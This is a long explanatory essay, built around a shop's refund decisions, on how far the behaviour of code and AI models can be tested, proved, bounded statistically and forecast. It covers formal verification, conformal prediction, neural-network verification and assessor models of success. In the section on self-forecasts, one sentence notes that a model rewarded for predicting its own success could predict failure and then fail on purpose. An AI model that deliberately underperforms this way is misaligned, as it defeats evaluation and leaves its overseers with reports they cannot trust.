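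The usual defence is *regression testing*, rerunning a fixed set of tests after each change. Programmers have long done this for code, where one new failure normally means something has broken. With a prompted model, one new failure may be due to chance, and the average over all the tests may hide a serious problem with one kind of request. *CASPER* (2026) therefore compares groups of related cases. The shop could put requests that mention illness in one group and requests about gifts in another.

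The shop should run the tests whenever it changes the prompt, the returns policy or the model. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends much the same for companies in regulated industries. The new version's answers can be worded differently, as long as it hasn't introduced errors or weakened any refusals that ought to stand. If the model's supplier offers fixed, dated versions, the shop can keep using the old one until the new one passes. The supplier may eventually withdraw the old version, so this mostly postpones the switch.

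### Repeatable but still hard to predict

A shop that wanted repeatable decisions could get them by running an open model on its own computers, never updating it, setting the temperature to 0 and using calculations that don't depend on the batch or on stored work. More simply, it could save every request with its decision and return the saved decision whenever exactly the same text arrived again.

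The second method would make even a coin toss repeatable. The shop could toss a coin for each new request, save the result and give the same answer whenever that request came again, but the manager still couldn't predict the answer to a new request.

Repeatability does have uses. If a customer complains, the shop can rerun her request, get the same refusal and look for the cause. According to *LLM-42*, people currently use repeatable generation mainly for this kind of debugging and checking.

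The manager can also predict something useful about a decision that isn't repeatable. If the model in the temperature example received the hospital request 1,000 times at temperature 1, she could expect about 200 approvals, but she couldn't predict which requests would be approved. At temperature 0, with repeatable calculations, she could try the request once and know that the model would always refuse it. But a customer who told the same story with a typing mistake might still be approved, and the manager wouldn't know until she tried that message too.

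## What can be guaranteed before a system runs?

The manager can't test every message a customer might send, so a guarantee has to cover requests that nobody has tested. For code, she may be able to get a proof about every possible input. For a trained or prompted model, she can usually get only a statement about how often it will be right, which depends on future requests resembling the ones she tested.

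### A proof about the refund program

Suppose the manager wants to be certain that the refund program never approves a request after day 30. A *formal proof* starts from a precise version of this property:

if decision = "approve" when the program ends, then days ≤ 30

The program has two branches. The first sets the decision to "approve" and runs only when `days <= 30 and unopened` is true, so `days` is at most 30 whenever it runs. The second sets the decision to "refuse", so the property can't fail there. One of the two branches must run, so the property holds for every request.

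This argument covers every number of days, whereas tests only sample them. If the programmer had typed 31 instead of 30, tests on days 10 and 45 would still have passed. Someone could test this program on every day of the year, but most programs have far too many inputs for that. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years.

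Proofs can also cover a program that runs again and again. Suppose the shop limits refunds to $500 a day. The program pays a refund only if the day's total would stay within $500, and then adds the refund to the total. The total starts at zero, and each request either leaves it unchanged or raises it to an amount the program has checked, so it can never exceed $500. That limit on the total is an *invariant*, a fact that every step preserves. The proof assumes that only one copy of the program runs at a time, because two copies could overpay, as they did when a customer clicked twice.

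A proof establishes only the property that someone wrote down. A program that refused everybody would also never approve a request after day 30. The manager could require more, such as that the program approve a request exactly when `days` is at most 30 and the item is unopened. The refund program provably meets this specification too, but it still approves the request whose purchase date was mistyped as a future date, and it refuses the customer who was in hospital. If the manager wanted an exception for her, that refusal is wrong even though it follows the specification.

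### Why no tool can check every program

No procedure can take an arbitrary program and always determine correctly, in a finite time, whether it has a given property of input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published this result, known as *Rice's theorem*, in 1953.

This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a tool could determine, for every refund program, whether it ever approves a request after day 30. Someone could then take any program P and write a refund program that first runs P and then approves every request. That refund program approves late requests only if P stops, so the tool's answer would also settle whether P stops. No procedure can do this for every P, so the tool can't exist.

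The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about a particular program, as with the two branches above. It also allows tools that sometimes return "don't know", and tools that accept only restricted programs, such as those without open-ended loops.

Some short programs are easy to read but hard to predict. One starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. People have tested every starting number up to more than 10²⁰, and the program has always stopped, but nobody has proved that it always will. The refund program is predictable because it is readable and has two branches and no loop.

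### What proofs cost for real software

In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) applied formal proof to a complete operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C. The kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware. They wrote an abstract specification of what each operation should do and a more detailed one that fixed the data structures and algorithms. They then proved that the C code follows the detailed specification and that the detailed specification follows the abstract one. A program called a proof assistant checked every step. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel can never crash or get stuck in an endless loop, even if the software running on it is malicious.

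Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took about 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20. Eleven of those went into seL4 itself and the rest into research and tools that other projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues thought they could do the proof for a similar kernel in about 6. Changes can also take a lot of work to verify. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code, but verifying the kernel again took about a person-year.

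Student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code. Verification then uncovered another 144, mostly simple errors such as typing mistakes or misreadings of the specification.

The original proof assumed that the hardware, the start-up code and the compiler all worked correctly. Trusting the compiler was a big assumption. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. They found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without any warning. One version of GCC, a popular compiler, mistranslated a five-line function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so the compiled code returned "true" when anyone reading the function would have predicted "false".

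One of the tested compilers, CompCert, comes with a proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers* reports that the work had taken about 100,000 lines of program and proof and six person-years by 2018. The random tests found bugs in CompCert, but in parts the proof didn't cover. In six years of processor time, the tests found no case where the development version of early 2011 produced wrong code.

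For some processors, a tool now checks seL4's compiled code against its C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, they still have to trust the hardware, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of assembly code. The proof that secrets don't leak does not cover leaks through timing. seL4's developers report that the verified code has had no functional defects since 2009, though they have found small defects in every kind of code the proofs don't cover. This is the project's own account, but the contrast is what one would expect if the proofs work.

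"No functional defects" means that the code matches its specification, but the specification could be wrong. Klein and colleagues accept this but argue that mistakes are easier to find in the abstract specification, which is a third the size of the C code. Trying to prove things about a specification also exposes its faults. The first stage of the proof led to about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the detailed one, and about half of these changes related to bugs in the algorithms or design. The developers still test verified code, partly to check that it does what they meant.

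### What a held-out test guarantees

A shop that trains a model to agree with its staff has no formula for the right decision, but it can count how often the model agrees with them. Suppose the model gives the staff's decision on 920 of 1,000 held-out requests. The measured rate p̂ is 0.92, and the shop wants to know the true rate p for all such requests. If the n test cases are independent draws from the same source, *Hoeffding's inequality* limits the chance that the two differ by a margin ε or more:

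Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, the shop sets the right-hand side to 0.05 and solves for ε:

ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n) = √(3.69/2000) ≈ 0.043

The margin is about 4.3 percentage points, so the shop can be 95% confident that the true rate is between 87.7% and 96.3%. If many shops ran tests like this, at most 5% of them would get a range that missed the true rate.

The formula doesn't depend on the model's size or design, so it works equally well for three weights and for billions. Nobody has to understand the model to use it. But the shop must not have used the test requests to train or choose the model. If it tried 20 models on the same requests and kept the best, it would need a margin of about 5.8 points to be equally confident.

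An average also gives little information about unusual customers. If only 20 of the 1,000 requests mention an illness, the margin for that group is about 30 points. Rare failures are also hard to rule out. A model that makes no mistakes in 1,000 independent tests could still be wrong up to about 3 times in 1,000, at 95% confidence. To show that it fails less than once in a million requests, the shop would need about three million tests without a failure.

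### Conformal prediction

Hoeffding's inequality gives the shop one number for all its requests. *Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible decisions for each new request. The set has a stated probability, such as 90%, of containing the right decision, which still means the one the staff would have made.

Suppose the shop sets aside 99 past requests that it didn't use for training. For each one, it calculates how badly the model did:

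score = 1 − (probability the model gave to the staff's decision)

The shop sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and takes the 90th as its cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.65, another invented number. For a new request, the shop keeps every decision with a score of at most 0.65, which means every decision the model gives a probability of at least 0.35.

The three-weight model gives the hospital request a probability of 0.79 for approval and 0.21 for refusal, so the set contains only "approve". Without the hospital stay, the probabilities would be 0.60 and 0.40, so the set would contain both decisions and the shop could pass the request to a member of staff.

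The 90% comes from an argument about ranks. If the new request comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the cut-off. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A bad model produces more sets that contain both decisions, which always include the right one but don't show which it is.

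The guarantee is an average over all requests, so the manager can't tell the customer who was in hospital that her approval is 90% certain to be correct. If 60% of the sets contain both decisions, all the mistakes must fall among the other 40%. If the sets miss the staff's decision 10% of the time overall, a quarter of the sets with a single decision are wrong.

Both methods assume that future requests come from the same source as the tested ones, so neither guarantee holds if the source changes, which is called distribution shift. If the shop starts selling phones, a phone request is no longer equally likely to have each rank among 99 requests about clothes. Customers can also cause a shift, since more of them will mention an illness once they hear that it helps. The proof about the refund program would still hold, because it covers every input, however common or rare.

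### Proofs about neural networks

It is also possible to prove properties of some trained networks, if those properties can be stated precisely. For the photo classifier in the earlier example, changing every brightness value by at most 0.01 can't move the score by more than 1. A photo that scores −1.5 therefore can't rise above −0.5, so no change of that size will make the classifier accept it.

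Deep networks are harder to verify because they apply another operation between their weighted sums, often replacing every negative total with zero. Verification tools calculate the lowest and highest value each total could have and carry these bounds through the layers. If the final bounds are too loose to settle the question, the tool splits the problem, for example into one case where a certain total is negative and another where it is positive. Each split can double the number of cases, so the usual obstacle is time. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent verification here, because such a network always finishes after a fixed number of steps.

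Developers of tools that verify neural networks compete every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, which its developers made in two months with the help of an AI coding tool, settled 3,108.

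The 94% score is not the share of all networks that the tools can verify, because entrants vote on which sets of problems count, and some sets leave out easy cases. The score also can't be compared directly with the previous year's, because the number of sets changed. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 sets in the main track, and there were 24 in 2026.

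Many of the problems concern *local robustness*, which means that no small change to a particular input alters the network's answer. Others limit a network's prediction error or require its output to rise when an input rises. One set contains 45 small networks that compute how an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs and 300 units, so engineers can state properties that cover ranges of flight conditions. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, some checks took days and others never finished. The 2026 contest allowed about two minutes per problem.

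The tools still struggle with larger and more complex networks. The contest included two *vision transformers*, image models with the same general design as language models. Their makers had cut them down to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights so that they could be verified, and the models classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. One network in the contest had 138 million weights, but it appeared in only 18 problems, some of which changed only a single pixel.

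Training for provable robustness also lowers accuracy. One image classifier trained this way labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, but a tool could prove for only 66.0% of test images that the label was correct and would stay the same if the image changed very slightly. For a similar network and changes four times as large, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

A proof of local robustness doesn't show that the answer is right. If the shop's classifier mistakes an opened box for an unopened one, a tool may be able to prove that it will make the same mistake on every slightly altered version of the photo. A proof that the classifier recognises opened boxes would be more useful to the shop, but it would require an exact description of which brightness values show an opened box, and nobody can write one.

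The proofs also have technical weaknesses. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but a running network rounds its sums, and Ladner and colleagues warn that the rounding can change the result in borderline cases. The tools can also have bugs. The tool that came fourth gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, although the winner gave only one.

### What can be guaranteed for a prompted model?

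The contest includes about a thousand problems in which a small network classifies sentences, for example by deciding whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the small network takes as input. Researchers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting lists. The tool has to prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in that box. The proof doesn't cover the language model, so the list for a new wording could fall outside the box.

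The manager could state one property of her prompted model precisely, that it never approves a refund after day 30. Tools that have trouble with 80,000 weights are far from proving this for a model with billions of weights and for every message a customer might write. This property also wouldn't be the whole specification, because she asked the model to approve reasonable requests, which is harder to state precisely. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that general-purpose models have no specification to verify them against, because they have no single task or range of inputs. It proposes forecasting where a model will succeed, though forecasting has limits too.

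Developers usually publish average scores on benchmarks instead, but a benchmark's mixture of easy and hard questions may differ from the shop's. Suppose a model is right on 95% of ordinary refund requests and 60% of those with special circumstances. If 2% of a benchmark's requests are special, the model will score about 94%. If 30% of the shop's requests are special, it will be right on about 84% of them, even though its accuracy on each kind is the same. The benchmark's questions may also have appeared in the model's training text, in which case they aren't held out.

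The shop can get a guarantee by having the manager decide 1,000 of its own requests, chosen at random, and then testing the prompted model on them. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the same margin of 4.3 points. This holds even though the model picks tokens at random, provided each test and each future reply uses the same settings. The guarantee lapses when the supplier updates the model.

Conformal prediction can work too. The manager could run the model ten times on each request and use the share of runs that gave each decision in place of the probability. This is harder for whole replies, because she has no short list of possible replies.

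#### Constrained decoding

The strongest guarantee for a prompted model is usually about the form of its output. With *constrained decoding*, ordinary code works out at each step which tokens could still lead to a valid reply. It sets the probability of all the others to zero and rescales the rest so they add up to 1. If the shop's payment code needs a reply in a certain data format, this can ensure that every completed reply has that format, provided the constraint code is correct. A reply that reaches its length limit may stop before it is complete.

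An output can have the correct format and still contain the wrong decision. Stoica and colleagues note that format rules typically describe an output's syntax, not its meaning. Constraining the output can also make the decision worse. In the temperature example, the model had a 10% chance of escalating the hospital request to a person. If the shop allows only "approve" and "refuse", the request always gets an automatic decision, with the chance of refusal rising from 70% to 78% and the chance of approval from 20% to 22%.

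The shop could also remove "approve" from the allowed decisions whenever the order is more than 30 days old. The proof about the refund program would then apply here too, so no late request could be approved. But that guarantee comes from the rule in the code, and the rule would always refuse the customer who was in hospital, however the model interpreted her message.

The model might still tell her in its reply that a refund is coming. Air Canada's chatbot caused a similar problem with words alone. Stoica and colleagues suggest checking such answers against a stated policy before a customer sees them. This is easy for a price or a date, which code can compare with a limit, but much harder for a promise, which the model could phrase in many ways.

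## How well can success and failure be forecast for a prompted model?

If the manager tests the prompted model on 1,000 of her own requests, she learns roughly how often it is right, but not which of tomorrow's decisions will be wrong. She can't predict those errors from Karpathy's rule that models do best where a machine can check the result either, because it applies to kinds of task rather than individual requests. She needs a forecast for each request so that she can give the doubtful ones to her staff.

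### Predicting whether an answer will be right

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that users of general-purpose models should aim to forecast success and failure. A forecaster only has to estimate the chance that the model's output will be *valid*, which can mean correct, safe or good by some other measure, and doesn't have to predict the output itself. The forecaster can be a person, the model itself, or an *assessor*, a separate model trained on records of the first model's successes and failures.

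The framework measures unpredictability by how badly the best affordable forecaster does. In its simplest form, the formula is:

Q = min over p̂ in F_b of E[ S(p̂(i, s, u), v) ]

Here i is the request, s is the system and u is the user. The forecast p̂ is a probability of success, and v is 1 if the system succeeds and 0 if it fails. S is a penalty for the gap between p̂ and v, and E is the average over all the cases the system is used on. F_b is the set of forecasters that someone can build with a budget b of data, time or computing power, and "min" means taking the one with the lowest average penalty. A common penalty is the *Brier score*, (p̂ − v)², which is 0 when a completely certain forecast is right and 1 when it is wrong.

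Sometimes nobody can get the penalty down to zero. If a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best forecast of heads is 0.7, and its average Brier score is:

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21

In the earlier invented example, the model refuses the hospital request 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, so its response is like a toss of this coin. If refusal is the right decision, even a forecaster who knows the model perfectly has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which more data wouldn't reduce. If approval is right, the model succeeds only 20% of the time. Its success is then easier to predict, and the average penalty falls to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

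*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends a good balance between how often a system succeeds and how well people can predict when it will succeed. It doesn't recommend minimising unpredictability alone, because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable.

The six imaginary self-driving cars show why the budget matters. If every trip either succeeds or fails, a forecaster who knows only the cars' shared average of 62.5% gets a penalty of 0.625 × 0.375 ≈ 0.234 for each car. A simple formula that uses either bends or fog does much better for two of the cars, and two more need a formula that uses both. A forecaster with a bigger budget might find a pattern in the last two.

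A system's output can be easy to predict even when its success isn't. Suppose the shop used a program that approved every refund. Everyone could predict its decisions, but to forecast which ones would be wrong, they would have to know the right decision for every request, which is the problem the program was supposed to solve.

#### What a forecast is worth to the shop

Suppose, as in an earlier invented example, that the prompted model is right on 95% of ordinary requests and 60% of those with special circumstances, and that 30% of the shop's requests are special. Overall, it is right on 84.5% of requests. A forecaster who always says 0.845 has an average penalty of about 0.131. One who can tell the two kinds of request apart, and says 0.95 for ordinary requests and 0.60 for special ones, has an average penalty of about 0.105.

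That is a modest improvement in the score, but it would allow the manager to let the model decide the ordinary requests and send the rest to her staff. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls such a set of requests a *validity envelope*, meaning the largest set of cases in which the system succeeds often enough and the forecasts are accurate enough.

An early experiment tried to predict when four versions of GPT-3 would succeed at turning messy text into tidy data. A small assessor estimated the chance of success from features of each task and of the model. Skipping every task with an estimated chance below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. GPT-3 is long out of date, and it failed often enough to give an assessor plenty of examples to learn from.

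### Rating what each question demands

An assessor needs features of each request that are related to success. For refunds, these could be the number of days since purchase and whether the message mentions an illness. These features are useless for a chemistry question, but people ask a general-purpose model about both refunds and chemistry.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 scales meant to rate the demands of any question, each running from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven concern abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other people's minds. Five concern knowledge, for example of the natural sciences or of everyday life. The last two rate how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. The time needed can increase without the question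 requiring more skill. For example, ten easy additions take longer than one but need no more mathematical skill.

The levels are meant to be absolute. At level 3, a group of 1,000 people should very probably include at least one who can answer, and each further level makes the group ten times larger. A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was out may score 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth measure, *unguessability*, is the chance of guessing wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

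The researchers collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and had GPT-4o rate each one. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with that consensus, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers then ran 15 language models on all the questions.

Each model's *ability* on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, provided nothing else about the question is harder. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences, and it averaged 62% on the questions used to work this out. Repeating the hardest of them 500 times would lower the average to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3.

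Comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands gives a forecast and a reason for it. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands on the same scales are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands more of the second ability than the model has.

#### Two ways to score a forecaster

To get more precise forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor for each of the 15 models. Each assessor was a *random forest*, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and its only inputs were the 19 numbers for each question. They evaluated the assessors in two ways.

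The first was how well it separated successes from failures. The usual measure is the *AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Suppose an assessor gave forecasts of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to three of the shop's decisions that turned out right, and 0.7 and 0.3 to two that turned out wrong. The right decision had the higher forecast in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong decision, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

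The second was *calibration*, which means that forecasts match how often the model succeeds. If an assessor gives each of 100 requests an 80% chance of success, about 80 should succeed. The *calibration error* is the average gap between the forecast chance and the actual success rate. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts can be useless. If the shop's model is right 90% of the time, a forecast of 90% for every request is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the manager decide which requests to check.

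The researchers compared their assessor with two others that worked from the text of each question. One was a random forest that used a numerical summary of the words, and the other was a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success. This table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight for the more accurate ones:

| Assessor | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks | AUROC, new benchmarks | Calibration error, new benchmarks |
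|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand scales | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model predicted as well as the demand-scale assessor, though it took 300 hours to train on a graphics processor and the demand-scale assessor took four seconds on a laptop chip once GPT-4o had rated the questions. The demand-scale assessor predicted clearly better only on unfamiliar material. When an entire benchmark was missing from its training data, the word-based assessor did slightly worse than guessing, presumably because it had learned which words went with failure in particular benchmarks and those patterns didn't carry over.

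The AUROC of 0.75 is probably the most relevant to the shop, because none of the benchmarks consists of refund requests. At that AUROC, the assessor rated the failure at least as safe as the success in a quarter of the pairs. The manager could probably get better forecasts by training an assessor on the shop's past refund requests, but she would first have to decide enough of them herself.

#### What the assessor may be picking up

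Some of the assessor's success comes from how people write benchmarks. In the *Nature* version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) also built an assessor that used only a question's unusualness, length and unguessability. It forecast fairly well without any information about the reasoning or knowledge the question required. So much of these models' predictability comes from whether they can guess the answer, whether they may have seen something similar in training, and how much work a question contains. Those features may help less with refund requests, which nearly all offer the same few decisions and take about the same time.

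The scales also miss differences in wording. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that two versions of a question would normally have the same demand ratings even if a model answers them differently. The assessor would therefore give the same forecast for two customers who told the same story in different words, even if the model approved one and refused the other. Some questions that seem unpredictable may have had an incorrect mark or a poor demand rating, so the results could understate how well the method works.

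Another weakness is that the benchmarks contain few questions that depend heavily on understanding other people, which is the skill the hospital request needs most. They also contain few very difficult questions and hardly any tasks in which a model takes many steps on its own.

The 15 models range from very old ones to OpenAI's o1 and small models that DeepSeek released around the start of 2025. Models have improved a lot since then, so the figures may not hold for current ones. *ADeLe*, a 2026 summary from Microsoft, one of the organisations behind the work, mentions GPT-5's gains in reasoning but does not report how well the method forecasts GPT-5's success.

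Microsoft also claims about 88% accuracy at predicting how models such as GPT-4o will perform on new tasks. This could easily mislead, because in the 2025 version 0.88 was GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, which isn't the percentage of forecasts that come true. On new benchmarks, its AUROC was 0.83. Even if 88% of the forecasts did come true, the right comparison would be with forecasting success every time, which would be correct about 71% of the time for GPT-4o.

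### Can people tell when a model will fail?

Most shops won't build an assessor, so the manager will form an impression of the model by using it. Developers do much the same. In *Prompts Are Programs Too!*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people who had written prompts for use inside software. The interviewees had a median of 8.5 years' programming experience and had typically written about ten such prompts. All 20 learned how a model would behave by running it, forming a hypothesis about the output, changing the prompt and trying again.

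Of the 20 experts, 11 said they weren't always confident in their understanding of the model, although experts usually understand their tools better than beginners do. One said they had never been confident in predicting a model's behaviour and probably never would be. Nine put solved examples in their prompts to improve the results, but three thought the model copied examples too closely. Some had followed their company's official advice and found that parts of it didn't work.

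One developer wanted short explanations of code and told the model to write so that a sixth grader could understand. The explanations came out too long. When the developer added that sixth graders don't really like reading, the explanations got shorter. This effect would have been hard to predict, and the same instruction might not work with another model.

Liang and colleagues recruited interviewees partly through their own contacts and asked them to describe their experience, so the interviews are evidence of developers' confidence rather than of how accurately they predict. Confidence and accuracy differed in Schuff and colleagues' experiment with the word-scoring program.

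A direct test is to ask people which questions a model will get right and then check. Zhou and colleagues describe one by Nicholas Carlini in which people's forecasts about GPT-4 were only marginally better than chance. They also cite work by Vafa and others, which found that people generalising from a model's earlier answers tended to expect too much of it, especially if the model was large and the stakes were high. This mistake is natural because it works with people. If a new employee explains consumer law correctly, the manager can reasonably assume that the employee can also count to 30, but a model that explains the law correctly may still miscount.

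#### Difficulty and avoidance

A 2024 study led by Zhou compared how hard people thought various questions were with how well GPT and LLaMA models answered them. According to *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, the human difficulty ratings predicted the models' performance well, but people didn't make good use of a question's difficulty when they had to spot and reject wrong answers.

The study divided the models' answers into correct, incorrect and *avoidant*, meaning that the model didn't really answer. If the shop's model replies that it can't decide about the hospital stay, a member of staff takes over and the customer waits a little longer, but nobody may notice a confident wrong answer. If two models were right equally often, the one that avoided more of the questions it couldn't answer would be much safer to use.

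Zhou and colleagues summarise the same study as showing that people's forecasts become less reliable as models become more capable. Difficulty could still be a good predictor. A stronger model may fail less often on easy questions but still fail on some of them, and people are least likely to look for those failures. The study's suggested remedy was to penalise mistakes on easy questions more heavily during training and teach models to decline questions that people would expect to be beyond them.

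Reading a model's answer doesn't necessarily help people judge whether it is correct. In research by Steyvers and others, which Zhou and colleagues also describe, people couldn't reliably tell whether a statement was correct from explanations written by a language model. Longer explanations made people more confident, whether or not the explanations were accurate.

Most of this evidence concerns models from 2024 or earlier. People have had more practice since then, but the models have also changed, so it is hard to say whether an experienced user would do better today.

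### Can a model forecast its own success?

A model could also estimate its own chance of success, and developers have several ways to get an estimate:

- They can read the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens in its answer.
- They can ask the model how likely its answer is to be true.
- They can run the same request several times and see how often the answers agree.
- They can train the model to estimate its chance of success before it answers.

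None of these numbers is necessarily a good forecast. The shop's model has a 0.70 chance of refusing the hospital request, but that isn't the chance that refusing is right. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time it is asked.

A model's own confidence has predicted its success quite well in some tests. In the experiment with messy data, GPT-3's confidence predicted its success slightly better than the assessor did. For the largest version, the Brier score was 0.096 for the model's confidence and 0.125 for the assessor. But a later study of more than 100 tasks, cited by Zhou and colleagues, found that an assessor predicted success better than the models' own confidence did. The results may differ because the studies used different tasks and models.

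Post-training can make self-forecasts worse. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports that language models were becoming better calibrated until fine-tuning and training on human preferences significantly reduced their calibration. OpenAI published evidence of this for GPT-4 in 2023. One possible reason is that people prefer confident answers, so a model trained on their ratings may learn to sound sure. Rewarding a model for accurate self-forecasts can also conflict with getting it to perform well, because the model can predict that it will fail and then fail on purpose.

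The methods also differ in how much computation they need. The shop has to generate an answer to read its probabilities, and several answers to check for agreement. An external assessor can flag a request for a member of staff before the model answers. It can also learn from other models' failures and forecast things besides correctness, such as whether a reply will be offensive. The shop could combine the two approaches by giving the assessor the model's stated confidence as another input.

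### Are better models easier to predict?

If a model never failed, forecasting would be trivial. But most models are far from that point, and on the way there the remaining failures could become either more regular or more surprising. The 2025 study gives some evidence on this, with accuracy measured on all 16,108 questions:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
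| Babbage-002 | 10% | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| o1-mini | 77% | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| o1 | 84% | 0.85 | 0.71 |

Up to GPT-4o, more accurate models were easier to predict. The two reasoning models at the bottom of the table were more accurate still, but their successes were harder to tell from their failures, particularly on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think this is mainly because the benchmarks had too few questions hard enough to challenge these models. If so, harder questions might remove the drop in predictability. Alternatively, reasoning at length may remove the failures caused by obvious difficulty and leave the unusual ones.

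The answer changes under the Brier score, which, unlike AUROC, depends on how common failures are. Forecasting only the average success rate would give a penalty of about 0.20 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for o1, because o1 fails less often. With the demand assessor, the penalty falls to roughly 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.10 for o1. These estimates are based on the number of forecasts in each tenth of the scale and assume that the forecasts are well calibrated, as they were on familiar tasks. So o1's results were easier to predict overall, but the assessor improved on the average forecast less for o1 than for GPT-4o.

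The assessor also predicted a greater than 90% chance of success for o1 on 55% of the questions, compared with 35% for GPT-4o. A user who wanted to delegate only questions above that threshold could therefore have delegated more to o1 than to GPT-4o.

A more accurate system can be less predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports that in a competition where AI agents had to find rewards in a virtual world, the entrant Sparklemotion was more accurate than Juohmaru but much less predictable. Someone who could hand over the tasks where success was doubtful might reasonably have chosen Juohmaru.

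The shop's staff also need more checks to find each mistake when mistakes are rarer. Suppose an assessor flags 60% of the model's mistakes for checking, along with 10% of its correct decisions (invented figures). If the model makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 requests, the staff check 150 requests and catch 60 mistakes, or one for every 2.5 checks. If a better model makes only 10 mistakes and the assessor flags the same percentages, they check 105 requests and catch 6 mistakes, or one for every 17.5 checks. Only 4 mistakes now reach customers instead of 40, but the staff will spend most of their time confirming correct decisions, and they may start to approve flagged decisions without looking.

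## How far can the output of code or of a task-specific model be explained?

Predicting how often a system is right doesn't explain why it refused a particular customer's refund. If explicit code made the decision, a programmer can usually trace the exact steps that led to it. If a task-specific model made it, how well the decision can be explained depends largely on whether the model is small enough to read. If it isn't, the shop has to rely on methods that explain the model from outside, and these can be wrong.

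### Tracing a refusal through code

Suppose the refund program also works out how much to pay, after taking off a restocking fee:

```
1  days = today - purchase_date
2  fee = price * 0.1
3  if days <= 30 and unopened:
4      decision = "approve"
5      amount = price - fee
6  else:
7      decision = "refuse"
8      amount = 0
```

An *execution trace* is a record of the steps a program took in one run, with the values it used. For the customer who was in hospital, line 1 set `days` to 31 and line 2 set the fee. The condition on line 3 was false, so lines 7 and 8 ran. The trace is accurate, but it includes line 2, even though the fee had nothing to do with the refusal. In a large program, irrelevant steps like this would make the relevant ones hard to find.

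*Program slicing* removes the lines that could not have affected a chosen value, such as `decision`. A programmer starts from that value and works backwards. Line 7 sets the decision, line 3 determines whether line 7 runs, and line 1 supplies the number that line 3 tests. The slice for `decision` contains lines 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7. A slice for this customer's request alone also leaves out line 4, because it never ran.

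The programmer can also change one fact and run the program again, which is a form of *counterfactual debugging*. If `days` is 30 instead of 31, the program approves the request. If the customer's message no longer mentions the hospital, the program still refuses the request, so the refusal depended on the number of days and not on the illness.

Changing one fact at a time can mislead when a request fails for two reasons. If the customer had also opened the item, the code would still refuse the refund after a programmer changed only the date or only the seal. The programmer might then wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Rerunning the code also doesn't help if the fault doesn't recur, as with the customer who clicked twice and got two refunds. To explain that kind of fault, the shop needs a trace of the original run.

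#### The Whyline experiment

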